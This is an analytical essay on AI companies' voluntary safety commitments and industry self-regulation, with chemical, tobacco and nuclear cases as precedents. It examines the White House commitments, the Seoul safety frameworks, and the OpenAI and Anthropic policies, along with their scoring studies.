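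Maxwell and colleagues tested the model on releases of toxic chemicals in US states. They used growth in the membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms reduced their releases more when the threat increased. This supports the claim that firms act voluntarily because they fear a law. But people who join conservation groups are also customers, employees and neighbours, and firms may have been responding to them in those roles. The result also doesn't show that the reductions prevented any laws.

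Innes and Sam (2008) found something closer to an exchange between firms and regulators in the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s 33/50 programme. More than 1,200 firms pledged to reduce emissions of 17 toxic pollutants by more than the law required. Firms joined partly because they expected regulators to scrutinise them less, and they were more likely to join if they operated in states with many environmentalists. Regulators did scrutinise participants less, and pollution fell.

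Voluntary measures can also have less political explanations. Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, mentions that pollution may be a symptom of inefficient production, in which case a firm saves money by reducing it. A firm with that motive would make the same cuts without the threat of a law. But the threat changes firms' incentives. In Egorov and Harstad's model, in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a firm is worse off for being able to regulate itself when there is no public regulator, because activists will keep up a costly boycott in the hope of forcing it to act. When there is a regulator, the firm regulates itself to pre-empt public rules.

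Firms can also behave well while lobbying for bad rules. De Bettignies and Robinson describe settings in which firms do best by lobbying for inefficient rules and then profiting from their reputation as good citizens under those rules. Society may gain or lose on balance, depending on how much it costs to capture the political process. This is one reason to compare AI developers' voluntary measures with their lobbying.

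### Whether modest steps reduce support for strict rules

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz ran experiments on environmental activists, ordinary Americans and government officials to test how voluntary measures affect political demand for regulation. Participants first said whether the government should adopt a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic containers for prepackaged food and drink. The researchers then asked them to suppose that companies were taking voluntary steps, and repeated the question.

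The steps varied in how many companies took part (all or half) and in how much the companies did. For plastic containers, the companies would use either 70% or 30% recycled content. For cars, the strict rule required at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020, and the companies would voluntarily reach either 50 or 40. The lower figure was a very modest offer, since the standards already in force required an average of 38 to 39 miles per gallon for cars and light trucks combined (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz 2018, *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*).

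The activists were 2,374 people affiliated with the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed a petition for action on climate change. The researchers also surveyed 1,708 members of the public and two samples of officials, one of 923 people and one of 608. They measured support for the strict rule on a scale from 0 to 100. Each activist considered three issues in turn, and the ranges below cover the average results for the first, second and third.

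| Voluntary step | Fall in support among Audubon affiliates (points) | Fall in support among petition signers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All companies do a lot | 20 to 21 | 17 to 19 |
| All companies do a little | 13 to 16 | 10 to 13 |
| Half the companies do a lot | 2 to 3 | 1 |
| Half the companies do a little | 1 to 3 | 0, or a rise of 1 |

Modest voluntary steps also reduced support for strict rules among the public and officials. People understandably want a law less when an industry has already done part of what it would require, but critics of self-regulation should worry that the size of that part mattered so little. Among the activists, support fell by a further 11 to 18 points when all the companies took part instead of half. When all of them took part, doing a lot instead of a little lowered support by only another 4 to 8 points.

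Malhotra (2019) described simulations of how this could affect politics. The side that wanted strict rules dominated in 68% of cases without self-regulation, 16% when the whole industry took weak steps, and 4% when it took substantial ones. An industry could therefore get most of the political benefit with much less effort. Malhotra concluded that industry-wide greenwashing may be effective, and that outside bodies may need to audit companies and tell the public what they find.

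These experiments are the best direct evidence for steps 3 and 4, but they probably overstate the effect of a typical announcement. The researchers told people to suppose that every company was taking the voluntary measure. Outside an experiment, people have to notice a promise and believe it, and they will also hear from its critics. Most of the strict rules in the experiments were bans, and someone who stops supporting a ban may still want a milder law.

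If the result carries over to AI, a joint pledge, such as the voluntary commitments leading developers made to the White House in 2023, should weaken support for a law more than a stricter policy at one company would. A single large developer could preserve that support by refusing to join.

### What members of Responsible Care did

Nash, who studied environmental codes adopted by American trade associations, found that they emerged in industries that citizens and government thought lacked self-control, could not be trusted or were inherently unsafe. The chemical industry, which adopted a programme called Responsible Care, fits this description. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

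The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, created Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to adopt it. Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered matters such as preventing pollution, preparing for emergencies and protecting workers, but they set no level of performance that a company had to reach. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it could choose its own target and could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices.

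Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check the report. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but it expelled none for this in the programme's first decade.

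In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared chemical companies in the programme with those outside it. They used 1987 to 1996 data from the EPA's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample contained 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated each facility's expected emissions from its size and type of production. A facility that emitted more than expected counted as dirty for its sector.

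Companies that were dirtier than others in their sector were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved on this measure more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a stricter method that controlled for lasting differences between companies. That method could detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. They therefore advised caution about claiming that the programme had slowed its members' improvement, but were more confident that it had not sped it up.

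The whole industry reduced its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and its rate of improvement rose after 1990. Non-members accounted for most of that acceleration. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have helped by drawing public attention to companies that hadn't joined. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. But anyone who took membership as a sign of a cleaner company would have been misled.

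King and Lenox contrasted this with the nuclear power industry, which also regulated itself through an association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. According to a study by Joseph Rees that they cite, the Institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It dealt with fewer companies, and they competed less because government regulated their business. Self-regulation also seems to have worked there partly because the Institute could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency with the power to close a plant. The Institute twice disclosed its own assessment of a plant to the Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

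The chemical industry later added outside checks. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry spokesman responded to the findings by saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party verification. Basta later wrote in the trade press that the development of the industry's voluntary programme was "remarkable" for its mandatory compliance and auditing, even if it had begun as a defence against "an avalanche of regulation". King and Lenox's data end in 1996, before the programme had certification, so they cannot show whether these changes made members cleaner. The changes do show that a weak voluntary programme can become stricter under criticism.

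### The Frank Statement

Responsible Care may have been a real attempt to improve that had no way to deal with companies that didn't try. The American tobacco industry is a clearer case of reassurance for its own sake. In late 1953, newspapers reported that researchers had produced tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar. On 4 January 1954, most of the major cigarette makers responded with an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers.

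The companies wrote that they believed their products were not harmful to health. They accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised to pay for research into smoking and health, and to set up a joint committee led by a respected scientist, with advisers from outside the industry. A reader in 1954 could reasonably have taken these promises as a sign of sincerity, since research costs money and independent scientists might find something the companies wouldn't like.

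The tobacco companies' private papers show that they wanted to reassure the public. In December 1953 their executives met in New York and hired Hill & Knowlton, a public relations firm. According to the firm's record of the discussions, the executives wanted an entirely "pro-cigarettes" campaign, and in its planning papers the firm treated the task as restoring public confidence. Earlier that year Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, had surveyed the research for his company and reported that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1972 Fred Panzer, an official at the industry's lobbying group, described the industry's strategy over nearly twenty years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

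Outsiders did not see most of these papers until the 1990s. An employee of a law firm working for the tobacco company Brown & Williamson leaked thousands of pages, and a lawsuit by Minnesota then forced the industry to release millions more. In 2006, the federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major companies had violated racketeering law by deceiving the public about smoking for decades. She relied heavily on the companies' own documents.

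Congress first required a health warning on cigarette packets in 1965, and no federal agency had broad authority over cigarettes until 2009. The Frank Statement alone cannot explain this delay, because the industry also had powerful allies in Congress from tobacco-growing states. But the statement shows that steps 2 to 4 can be a deliberate plan, and that paying for research can be part of such a plan.

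Leading AI developers differ importantly from the cigarette makers in often saying that their product could be extremely dangerous. Their safety claims resemble the Frank Statement mainly in promising research. The public could easily check that the tobacco committee existed and had money, but not whether the companies would act on its findings. The best evidence of that came from papers written for colleagues, which emerged about forty years later.

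### How a weak AI safety law can backfire

An industry that cannot prevent a law may still get a weak one. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, used a mathematical model to show how such a law could leave AI less safe than no law would. In their model, a generalist company builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Each can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

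The numbers below come from the simplest version of the model, multiplied by 100 for easier reading. They assume the companies always split the revenue equally, whereas in the full model they bargain over the split. Each point of safety in the final product brings in $1. A company that adds *x* points of safety pays *x*<sup>2</sup>/100 dollars, so each further point costs more than the last.

Without regulation, the generalist adds 25 points of safety and stops, because the next point would cost slightly more than the 50 cents it would bring in. The specialist adds another 25 for the same reason. The product then has a safety of 50, and each company earns $25 in revenue, spends $6.25 on safety and keeps $18.75.

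Now suppose that the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to have a safety of at least 49, which is just below what the companies were already achieving. It requires nothing of the generalist. The effect unfolds as follows:

1. The generalist sees that the specialist must reach 49 whatever the generalist does, or else abandon the product.
2. The generalist therefore adds no safety at all and saves its $6.25.
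3. The specialist has to add all 49 points itself, at a cost of $24.01. Its share of the revenue is $24.50, so it makes a profit of 49 cents, which is still better than giving up.
4. The specialist stops at 49, because any further point would cost it more than it would earn.

The product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule. The generalist's profit has risen to $24.50, and the specialist's has almost disappeared. Without the rule, a generalist that added nothing would have had a product with a safety level of only 25, because the specialist would have added just its usual 25 points. The rule guarantees the generalist that the specialist will do the work.

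Laufer and his co-authors also considered a stricter regime, in which the generalist must reach 50 and the final product must reach 100.

| Rule | Safety added by generalist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 50 | $18.75 | $18.75 |
| Final product must reach 49 | 0 | 49 | $24.50 | $0.49 |
| Generalist must reach 50, final product 100 | 50 | 100 | $25.00 | $25.00 |

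Under the stricter rules, both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Each would have done more if the other had too, but neither could trust the other to keep such a promise. The law makes the promise binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies sometimes call for regulation. If so, a developer could support a strict law out of ordinary self-interest, and the law might still be a good one.

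They proved that, in this simple version, some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire no matter how the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. In a more complicated example, with three specialists and spending on performance as well as safety, such a rule made two of the three products less safe.

The model concerns mandatory rules, so it doesn't show that voluntary measures backfire. It also assumes that a regulator can measure safety and enforce the minimum strictly, that safer products earn more, and that the generalist has no rivals. Nobody has tested it on real AI companies. Its practical lesson is that an AI safety law that applies only to the companies using the largest developers' models can leave those developers free to do less about safety than before.

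### Limits of the comparisons

Researchers were able to study Responsible Care because American law made factories report their emissions. King and Lenox wrote that in many industries an investigation like theirs "would be almost impossible". No public inventory records how much danger each AI developer creates, so if a voluntary AI programme attracted the worst performers, outsiders might not notice for years.

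Partial cuts in pollution still help, which may not be true of measures against the catastrophe that many people fear from AI. Cutting emissions by 40% does much of the good of cutting them by 60%, which is why pre-emption can leave the public no worse off in the model of Maxwell and his co-authors. But if a safeguard against losing control of an AI system is useful only when it is nearly complete, people who understood this would not give up a campaign for a law in return for a half-measure. Voluntary measures would then hold off a law only if the public misjudged them. That seems more likely for AI than for chemicals, since experts themselves disagree about which AI safeguards would work.

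There are few leading AI developers, as there were few nuclear power companies. Their small number makes it easier for them to watch one another, but also to agree on the kind of industry-wide pledge that reduced support for strict rules in the experiments. The nuclear companies also had a regulator that could shut them down.

Voluntary measures can also fail to prevent regulation. Malhotra gave the example of JUUL, a maker of nicotine vaping devices, which restricted shop sales of its sweet and fruity flavours to prevent stricter rules. In January 2020, less than a year after he wrote this, the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it would act against unauthorised vaping cartridges in every flavour except tobacco and menthol.

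Sometimes a voluntary measure helps bring about a good law. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, in its spray cans, while other manufacturers were still defending the chemicals. Three years later, US federal agencies banned chlorofluorocarbons from nearly all spray cans. Johnson Wax had shown that the products could be made without them, which made it harder for its competitors to argue that a ban was impractical. The company also had little to lose from a law that made its competitors do the same, because it had already changed its own products.

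## Checking what was promised and whether it was done

The AI industry has no equivalent of the chemical industry's emissions reports, so an outsider who wants to test an AI developer's sincerity usually starts with its promises. Developers have made many since 2023, some to governments and some in their own policies. The outsider has to work out what a developer promised before checking whether it kept the promise, and this first step can take most of the effort.

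### Five questions to ask about a promise

If a promise is checkable, a stranger can answer these questions from its text:

1. Who has to act?
2. What do they have to do?
3. When, or in what circumstances, do they have to do it?
4. Who checks that they have done it, and who learns the result?
5. What happens if they haven't?

Companies that signed commitments at the White House in 2023 promised to protect the weights of their most advanced models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The commitments include "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it" (reproduced in Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

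The clause clearly requires the company to act, but it only partly specifies what the company must do, because the company decides whose job requires access. It also doesn't set a date, specify who will check compliance or include any consequence for a breach.

A checkable promise might read as follows (the details are invented). By 1 March, the head of security will reduce the number of employees who can copy the weights of the company's best model to 40. An outside auditor will count them twice a year and publish whether the company is within the limit. If it isn't, the company will tell the government within 30 days and release no new model until the auditor confirms that it is within the limit.

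The new version may be no better as a safety measure. Forty people may be too many, or the main danger may come from hackers outside the company. But critics can now argue about the number 40, and everyone can see whether the company reached it.

Whether a statement is a promise can depend on a single word. A company that says it "will" test a model has committed to doing so, while one that says it "may" test the model "as appropriate" can still decide not to. Exceptions also leave the decision to the company if it alone judges whether they apply.

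### How developers write about responsibility

For *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each site for words such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability", took the top 25 results for each company, and finished collecting by July 2025. The set contained 38 company updates, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages. They used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how a text gives some people authority and leaves others out.

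They distinguished responsibility, a duty to prevent future harm, from accountability, an obligation to explain and justify past harm. The companies wrote a great deal about responsibility but spread it across many groups. They wrote that users should not trust AI too much, governments should act promptly, and researchers and civil society should collaborate. Google did write that companies and developers are on the front line against bad actors. But the documents rarely made clear who would face consequences if a model hurt someone.

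OpenAI, for example, wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". This answers only one of the five questions, which is who has to act. Google came closest to discussing what should follow a failure when it advised governments to be cautious about legal liability for AI. It argued that the wrong rules could assign blame unfairly, hold back innovation or reduce safety. It said governments should change the law only after thorough research showed that existing law had failed.

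All three companies also described safety as work that never ends. OpenAI wrote that it can learn only so much from laboratory testing, so it releases systems gradually and learns from how people use them. This may well be true, but it also means there is no date on which an outsider could say the company had failed to make a system safe, because the company can treat any harm as part of the learning process.

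The findings have limits. More than a third of the documents were opinion pieces, where readers wouldn't expect precise obligations. De and colleagues did not compare the companies with car makers or drug companies, so they cannot show that AI developers are unusually vague. They studied only public documents and warn that their readings are interpretive. Google also did not ask for control over everything, since it wrote that some uses of AI could change society so much that leaving the standards to companies would be undemocratic.

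### What OpenAI's framework requires and what it permits

Developers make more specific promises in their safety frameworks, the policies they publish on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework and published a second edition in April 2025.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, went through this edition clause by clause, using a scale from affordance theory, which studies what an object lets people do with it. For example, a speed bump strongly discourages fast driving, while a locked gate refuses it by blocking the road. On this scale, a policy can demand, request, encourage, allow, discourage or refuse an action, and only a demand or a refusal leaves no choice.

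| Practice | Grade from Coggins and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Testing for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement risks | Requested |
| Research into nuclear and radiological weapons and into AI that goes "rogue" | Requested, without systematic testing |
| Testing for most other risks, such as fraud or loss of privacy | Allowed |
| Advice on safeguards from an internal Safety Advisory Group when a model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability | Requested |
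| Rejection of that advice by the chief executive | Allowed |
| A decision by the chief executive without the group | Allowed |
| An attempt by the group to block such a decision | Refused |
| Review and reversal of decisions by a committee of the board | Requested |

An analysis of OpenAI's framework found no practice that the framework demands. This is less striking than it sounds, because part of the reason given is that the framework is materially "nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no company's voluntary policy could demand anything. The analysis's grades are more useful for comparing clauses within the framework. For example, OpenAI states plainly that the advisory group cannot hold up a decision, but is much less clear about when the board should step in.

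The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates also appoints the group's members and decides what resources the work receives. The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse his decisions. Coggins and colleagues doubt the committee's independence because they say Altman helps lead it. They cite OpenAI's May 2024 announcement of the committee, but Altman left it that September. Their broader worry doesn't depend on this mistake, because the text allows the board to intervene but doesn't require it to.

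They also claim that the framework "encourages" the release of models with "Medium" capability to cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Permits" would be a fairer word, but the framework does ask for no extra safeguards until a model reaches High. OpenAI dropped the first edition's Low and Medium levels because they had played no practical part in its decisions. It had already released its o1 model after rating it Medium for chemical and biological risks.

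Another clause says OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a system with High or Critical capability. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Coggins and colleagues take this as support for the idea that unregulated developers will race to the bottom. The clause weakens the original promise, but the duty to announce the change is one of the framework's more checkable ones. OpenAI would break its commitment if it lowered its safeguards for this reason without telling the public.

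### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that carries no legal penalty if broken. The White House published the promises in a three-page document but set up no system for checking whether the companies kept them.

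Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on the original wording. They looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses. For questions about a particular model, they used the company's flagship. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator, making 480 judgements each, and the whole team discussed the scores on which the two disagreed.

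The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least fifteen months before. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more than the companies' scores.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
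|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images so that people can identify them | 4 | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on capabilities, limits and safety | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming (trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its flaws) | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
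| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The two figures for model weights come from an inconsistency in the study. The summary reports an average of 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero, but the detailed score table gives one of those 11, the data company Palantir, full marks. That raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. Either way, weight security has the lowest average of the eight commitments.

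Wang and colleagues scored the commitment on weights, for example, on three indicators taken from its wording: whether the company keeps the weights in a suitably secure environment, whether it has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff, and whether it limits access to people who need it for their work.

| Indicator | Anthropic | Amazon | Adobe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure environment | Yes. It describes controls meant to protect weights, such as requiring two people to act together. | Yes. It describes how its cloud service protects weights. | No evidence found |
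| Insider threat programme | Yes. Its safety framework refers to one. | No evidence found for its flagship model | No evidence found |
| Access limited to relevant staff | No. Its framework mentions tools for managing access, but doesn't say that they restrict access to weights. | No evidence found | No evidence found |
| Score | 67% | 33% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues wanted evidence that an outsider could read, and Anthropic lost a point because one phrase was missing from what it had published. It would still be surprising if Anthropic let any employee copy the weights, since it requires two people to act together.

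Other commitments were harder to turn into questions. For example, the companies had promised to protect children without explaining how. The scorers gave credit for any reasonable step, even if the same company did other things that worked against it. Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes some child abuse impossible to detect.

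The two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of the judgements, even though they used the same evidence rules and had helped write the criteria. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments, so the companies and the public were unlikely to interpret them the same way either.

Even the scope of the promises was uncertain. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4. A company that never built such a model could have ignored most of the commitments without breaking them. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best.

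### What a zero means

A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found too little public evidence that the company had done what the indicator describes. The company may have broken its promise, kept it privately, or published something too vague to count. Adobe, for instance, said that it did some internal red-teaming but scored zero because it was unclear which risks the work covered. The researchers may also have missed a document, since companies often bury or remove old pages.

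Only the commitment on public reporting obliged the companies to publish anything, so a zero there is fairly close to a broken promise. A zero on weight security is much weaker evidence of insincerity, because a company that takes security seriously may not want to describe its defences to thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that each indicator had been met publicly by at least one company, so others could probably reveal more without harm.

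Silence about rewards for reporting flaws is more telling, because a company that wants outsiders to look for flaws has every reason to advertise the reward. Yet eight companies scored zero on that commitment.

High scores need the same care. Most companies received full points for marking AI-made audio and images, but some had no product that made either. Anthropic received all four points because it had no such product. Without those indicators, it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77%, instead of 80%. Companies that mostly don't develop models got no similar allowance on weight security, although they may have had few weights to protect.

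A "yes" also doesn't show that the promise changed anything. Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since customers want to know. A company that didn't care about safety would publish this information just as readily, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and publishing it is almost no evidence of sincerity. Sharing unpublished information with the government is stronger evidence. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on that indicator, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models directly.

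The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than a year to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, those companies were partly promising to do what they already did.

Some companies have also assessed themselves, and Wang and colleagues disagreed with several of their claims. Meta counted its public reports as sharing information with other companies and governments. Salesforce pointed to a programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but had not stated that the programme covered its AI systems. Anthropic published a page listing its commitments and what it has done on each. The page doesn't prove that Anthropic kept them all, but critics can use it to see where to look.

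### Who published a framework after Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. This promise was easier to check than most of those made at the White House, because anyone could look for the frameworks and they were due by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 companies that had published a safety framework. Ten were among the original 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Magic and NVIDIA, made the commitment later. The paper also lists six companies that had promised a framework but not published one, including the original signatories Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining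 two original signatories, IBM and Samsung, appear in neither list.

At least four of the original 16 companies had therefore failed to publish a framework, a simple step they had promised in front of several governments. This is stronger evidence of a broken promise than a zero in the White House study, because the companies had promised to publish, and a framework that nobody can find has not been published. But most signatories did publish one, including the American companies with the most advanced models. Companies that had made no such promise, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, had not published frameworks either.

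### What the frameworks promise

A company could keep the Seoul promise with a weak document. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed the contents of the 12 frameworks. Their study first appeared in December 2025, and the scores below come from a 2026 revision.

The researchers used 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave equal weight to four areas: how a company identifies risks, how it decides which risks are acceptable, what it does to reduce risks, and who oversees this work. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. A company scored higher for writing "we will" than for writing "we may consider". One or two researchers gave the first scores, and two others reviewed them for consistency.

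Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, came next with 24%, followed by Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere was last with 8%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42 write its framework, which may explain why it fits the criteria relatively well.

The criteria were deliberately demanding, so a low score doesn't show that a company is dangerous. A more revealing result is that a company could have scored 54%, three times the median, by copying the best treatment of each criterion from the other frameworks. Each of those commitments was already in some company's framework.

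| Question | A relatively firm answer | What was usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Microsoft gives named categories of senior executives authority over risks. | Seven companies scored 10% or less for saying who is responsible for a risk. |
| What must they do? | Meta lists catastrophic outcomes that it must try to prevent. | No company set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as how often users may get past them. |
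| When? | Naver tests every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold. | Seven companies scored 10% or less for saying how often they test. |
| Who checks? | G42 commits to external audits every year. | No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. |

Even the firmer answers have gaps. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, not whether they worked. xAI defined the harm from misuse that it wanted to avoid as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. No company gave both the size of a harm and the highest probability of that harm it would accept. Without a probability, nobody can tell whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of the harm xAI described would break its promise.

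Knowing that a company has a safety committee reveals little about the committee's power. Stelling and colleagues rated OpenAI's advisory group and its board committee at 90% each, although Coggins and colleagues were worried about the weakness of both bodies. Those scores measured whether OpenAI's framework gave it an advisory group and a board committee on risk, which it did. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI only 50% on whether anyone could challenge management, because its leaders can decide without the advisory group.

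These scores also cover only what developers wrote. Stelling and colleagues mention one case where a developer acted differently. xAI had committed to sharing its test results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A draft of its framework had also set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on cyberattacks, and xAI published the final framework the next month without the limits. Outsiders could notice this because the draft had contained numbers. A company that had promised only to "manage cyber risks responsibly" could have released the same model without contradicting itself.

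Companies can change their frameworks at any time. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. Anthropic's leading score is for a version it replaced in February 2026. Anyone checking a promise therefore needs the version in force on the day of the decision, and should compare it with the versions before and after. Broader ratings, such as the AI Safety Index, also count research and other conduct, and can rank the same companies differently.

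Laws have begun to set penalties for breaches. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The law makes a firm promise more believable, though a million dollars is a small sum for the largest developers. It also gives companies a reason to write "may" instead of "will", so a framework that becomes vaguer after such a law may reflect legal advice as much as reduced concern for safety.

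### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All the companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump also said he would name someone to oversee it.

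The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by providing for an auditor. An outsider can easily confirm that a company has hired an auditor and set up a committee. It is harder to learn whether the committee can stop a release, and whether the auditor tests the safeguards or only confirms that staff followed the company's procedures. It also matters who chooses the auditor and whether the public sees the findings.

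Companies face no legal penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", but a company loses goodwill only if people hear about a breach, so without published audits the companies would risk little by breaking it.

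## Promises to stop development, and what happened when stopping became costly

Stopping work on its next model costs an AI company far more than hiring an auditor. Several developers had promised to do this too if their models became dangerous before their safeguards were ready. In such a promise, called a pause commitment, the developer says it will stop training or releasing models if stated conditions arise.

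A developer loses nothing by promising to stop, or by keeping that promise before the conditions for stopping arise. Once they arise, it has to hold back its most valuable product while its competitors carry on. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause would cost $2 billion in lost business and breaking the promise would cost $300 million in lost trust. An insincere developer will make the promise because it can break it later and lose the smaller sum. A sincere developer that values the accidents prevented at $2.5 billion will also make the promise, and will keep it. Outsiders therefore learn much more from what each developer does when the conditions arise than from the promise.

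An insincere developer may also lose less by withdrawing its promise early than by breaking it. If early withdrawal loses it only $100 million in trust, it will withdraw when it sees the conditions for stopping approaching, and will never have broken its word. But a sincere developer might also withdraw if it comes to believe that a less careful rival would cause the same accidents anyway. It may then value its own pause at only $500 million and no longer think it worthwhile. Anthropic gave roughly this reason when it changed its pause commitment in February 2026.

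### Anthropic's policy before and after version 3.0

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum post from that time, said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, was mainly for models that could help people with modest expertise make chemical or biological weapons.

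The last version before the change was 2.2, from May 2025. Anthropic promised in it to monitor each model during the first stage of training. If a model proved at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would "pause training" until it had put that security in place and established that it was sufficient. In the worst case, Anthropic would withdraw a model from use or delete its weights.

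This was a firm promise by the industry's standards, but it allowed exceptions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, could approve quicker interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic expected such measures to be available in nearly all cases. A footnote also let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, as long as Anthropic admitted the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said the old rule would stop training unless Anthropic could be certain that its AI would be safe, but the rule had never required certainty.

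Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.0 (2026), separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". An appendix lists the circumstances in which it still promises to delay. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one.

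| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must stop | A model in training needs ASL-3 security that is not yet in place | It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and either no competitor will soon have one or all such competitors have strong safeguards |
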